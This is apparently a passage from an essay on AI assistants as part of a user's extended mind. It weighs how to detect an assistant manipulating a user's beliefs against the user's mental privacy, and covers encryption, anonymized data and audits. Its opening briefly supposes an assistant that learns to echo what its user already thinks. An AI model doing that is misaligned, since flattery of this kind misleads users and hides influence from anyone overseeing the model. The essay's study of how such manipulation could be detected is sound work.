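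Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far people's conclusions differ from an AI system's suggestions under matched conditions. If Inga's conclusions grow closer to her assistant's suggestions each year, that could be a warning sign. But an assistant that keeps notes on her may also be learning to suggest what she already thinks. Researchers would have to find out whether her conclusions or its suggestions changed first.

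Someone who has read the same newspaper for thirty years also lacks a baseline, because they have no opinions from before its influence. This makes the newspaper's total effect hard to measure, but people can still find out that an owner ordered it to suppress a story. Similarly, logs and tests of an assistant can provide evidence of manipulation even if nobody can ever determine what Inga would have believed without the assistant.

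### Watching a mind to protect it

To look for manipulation, someone may have to read what users store and what they ask, and learn how far they trust the answers. If an assistant is part of its user's mind, this means looking inside that mind. The philosopher Orestis Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind a device extends should have access to the information in it. Clowes and colleagues call this the "For My Eyes Only" principle.

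Palermos starts from the fact that other people can hardly read the detailed contents of a brain, and that human psychology may not cope well without this privacy. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos suggests that the law might give such information absolute protection, or that companies might have to encrypt it so that nobody else could read it, whatever the law said. Palermos also acknowledges that public safety would suffer if investigators could never read it, even to prevent a terrorist attack. Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights* (2026) discusses Palermos's later book, which extends the argument from mental privacy to mental and personal integrity.

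Clowes and colleagues object that a company can't follow the principle without first finding out which of its files are part of someone's mind. As with the consent rule, the company would have to monitor how closely each person relies on those files.

The company could again avoid this by treating everyone alike and encrypting all its users' files. Encryption would also prevent some tampering, since a provider that can't read Otto's entry can't quietly change "53rd" to "51st". But an assistant has to read its notes to use them, so the unencrypted text must exist somewhere, perhaps only on Otto's own device. Encryption would also stop outside inspectors from reading the notes.

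Secrecy can also make information less reliable. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that uses DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, to tell people about works of art. Even if the database were part of some users' minds, restricting access to it would be a mistake, because errors get corrected when many people can see them. That is a good reason to keep shared facts public, but it doesn't justify publishing personal information such as Otto's appointments.

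Removing names from the data protects people less than it seems to. In another of their examples, an imaginary company called Mass Analytica anonymizes its users' records, then trains a system on them to predict which kinds of voters are easy to influence. Data collected for oversight could be misused in the same way. A list of people who never check their assistant's answers, made to help a regulator decide whom to protect, would also help a manipulator choose targets.

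Sharma and colleagues had to make this trade-off. They used software that summarised groups of similar conversations, and say that nobody viewed users' data without permission. Privacy restrictions also limited them to analysing one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a person over months, which is how gradual influence would be easiest to see. A strict reading of Palermos's principle might forbid even this study, because the software still processed what people wrote.

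On the embedded view, the records are private but not part of anyone's mind, so a court could weigh privacy against the need for an inspection, as it does with bank statements. On the extended view, the case for refusing an inspection is stronger, but it needn't rule out all oversight. Testers can use invented customers, and an outside body can check a log's fingerprints without reading the notes. Users can also show an auditor their records, as people tell a doctor what they have been thinking, though a user who trusts her assistant completely has no reason to ask for an audit.
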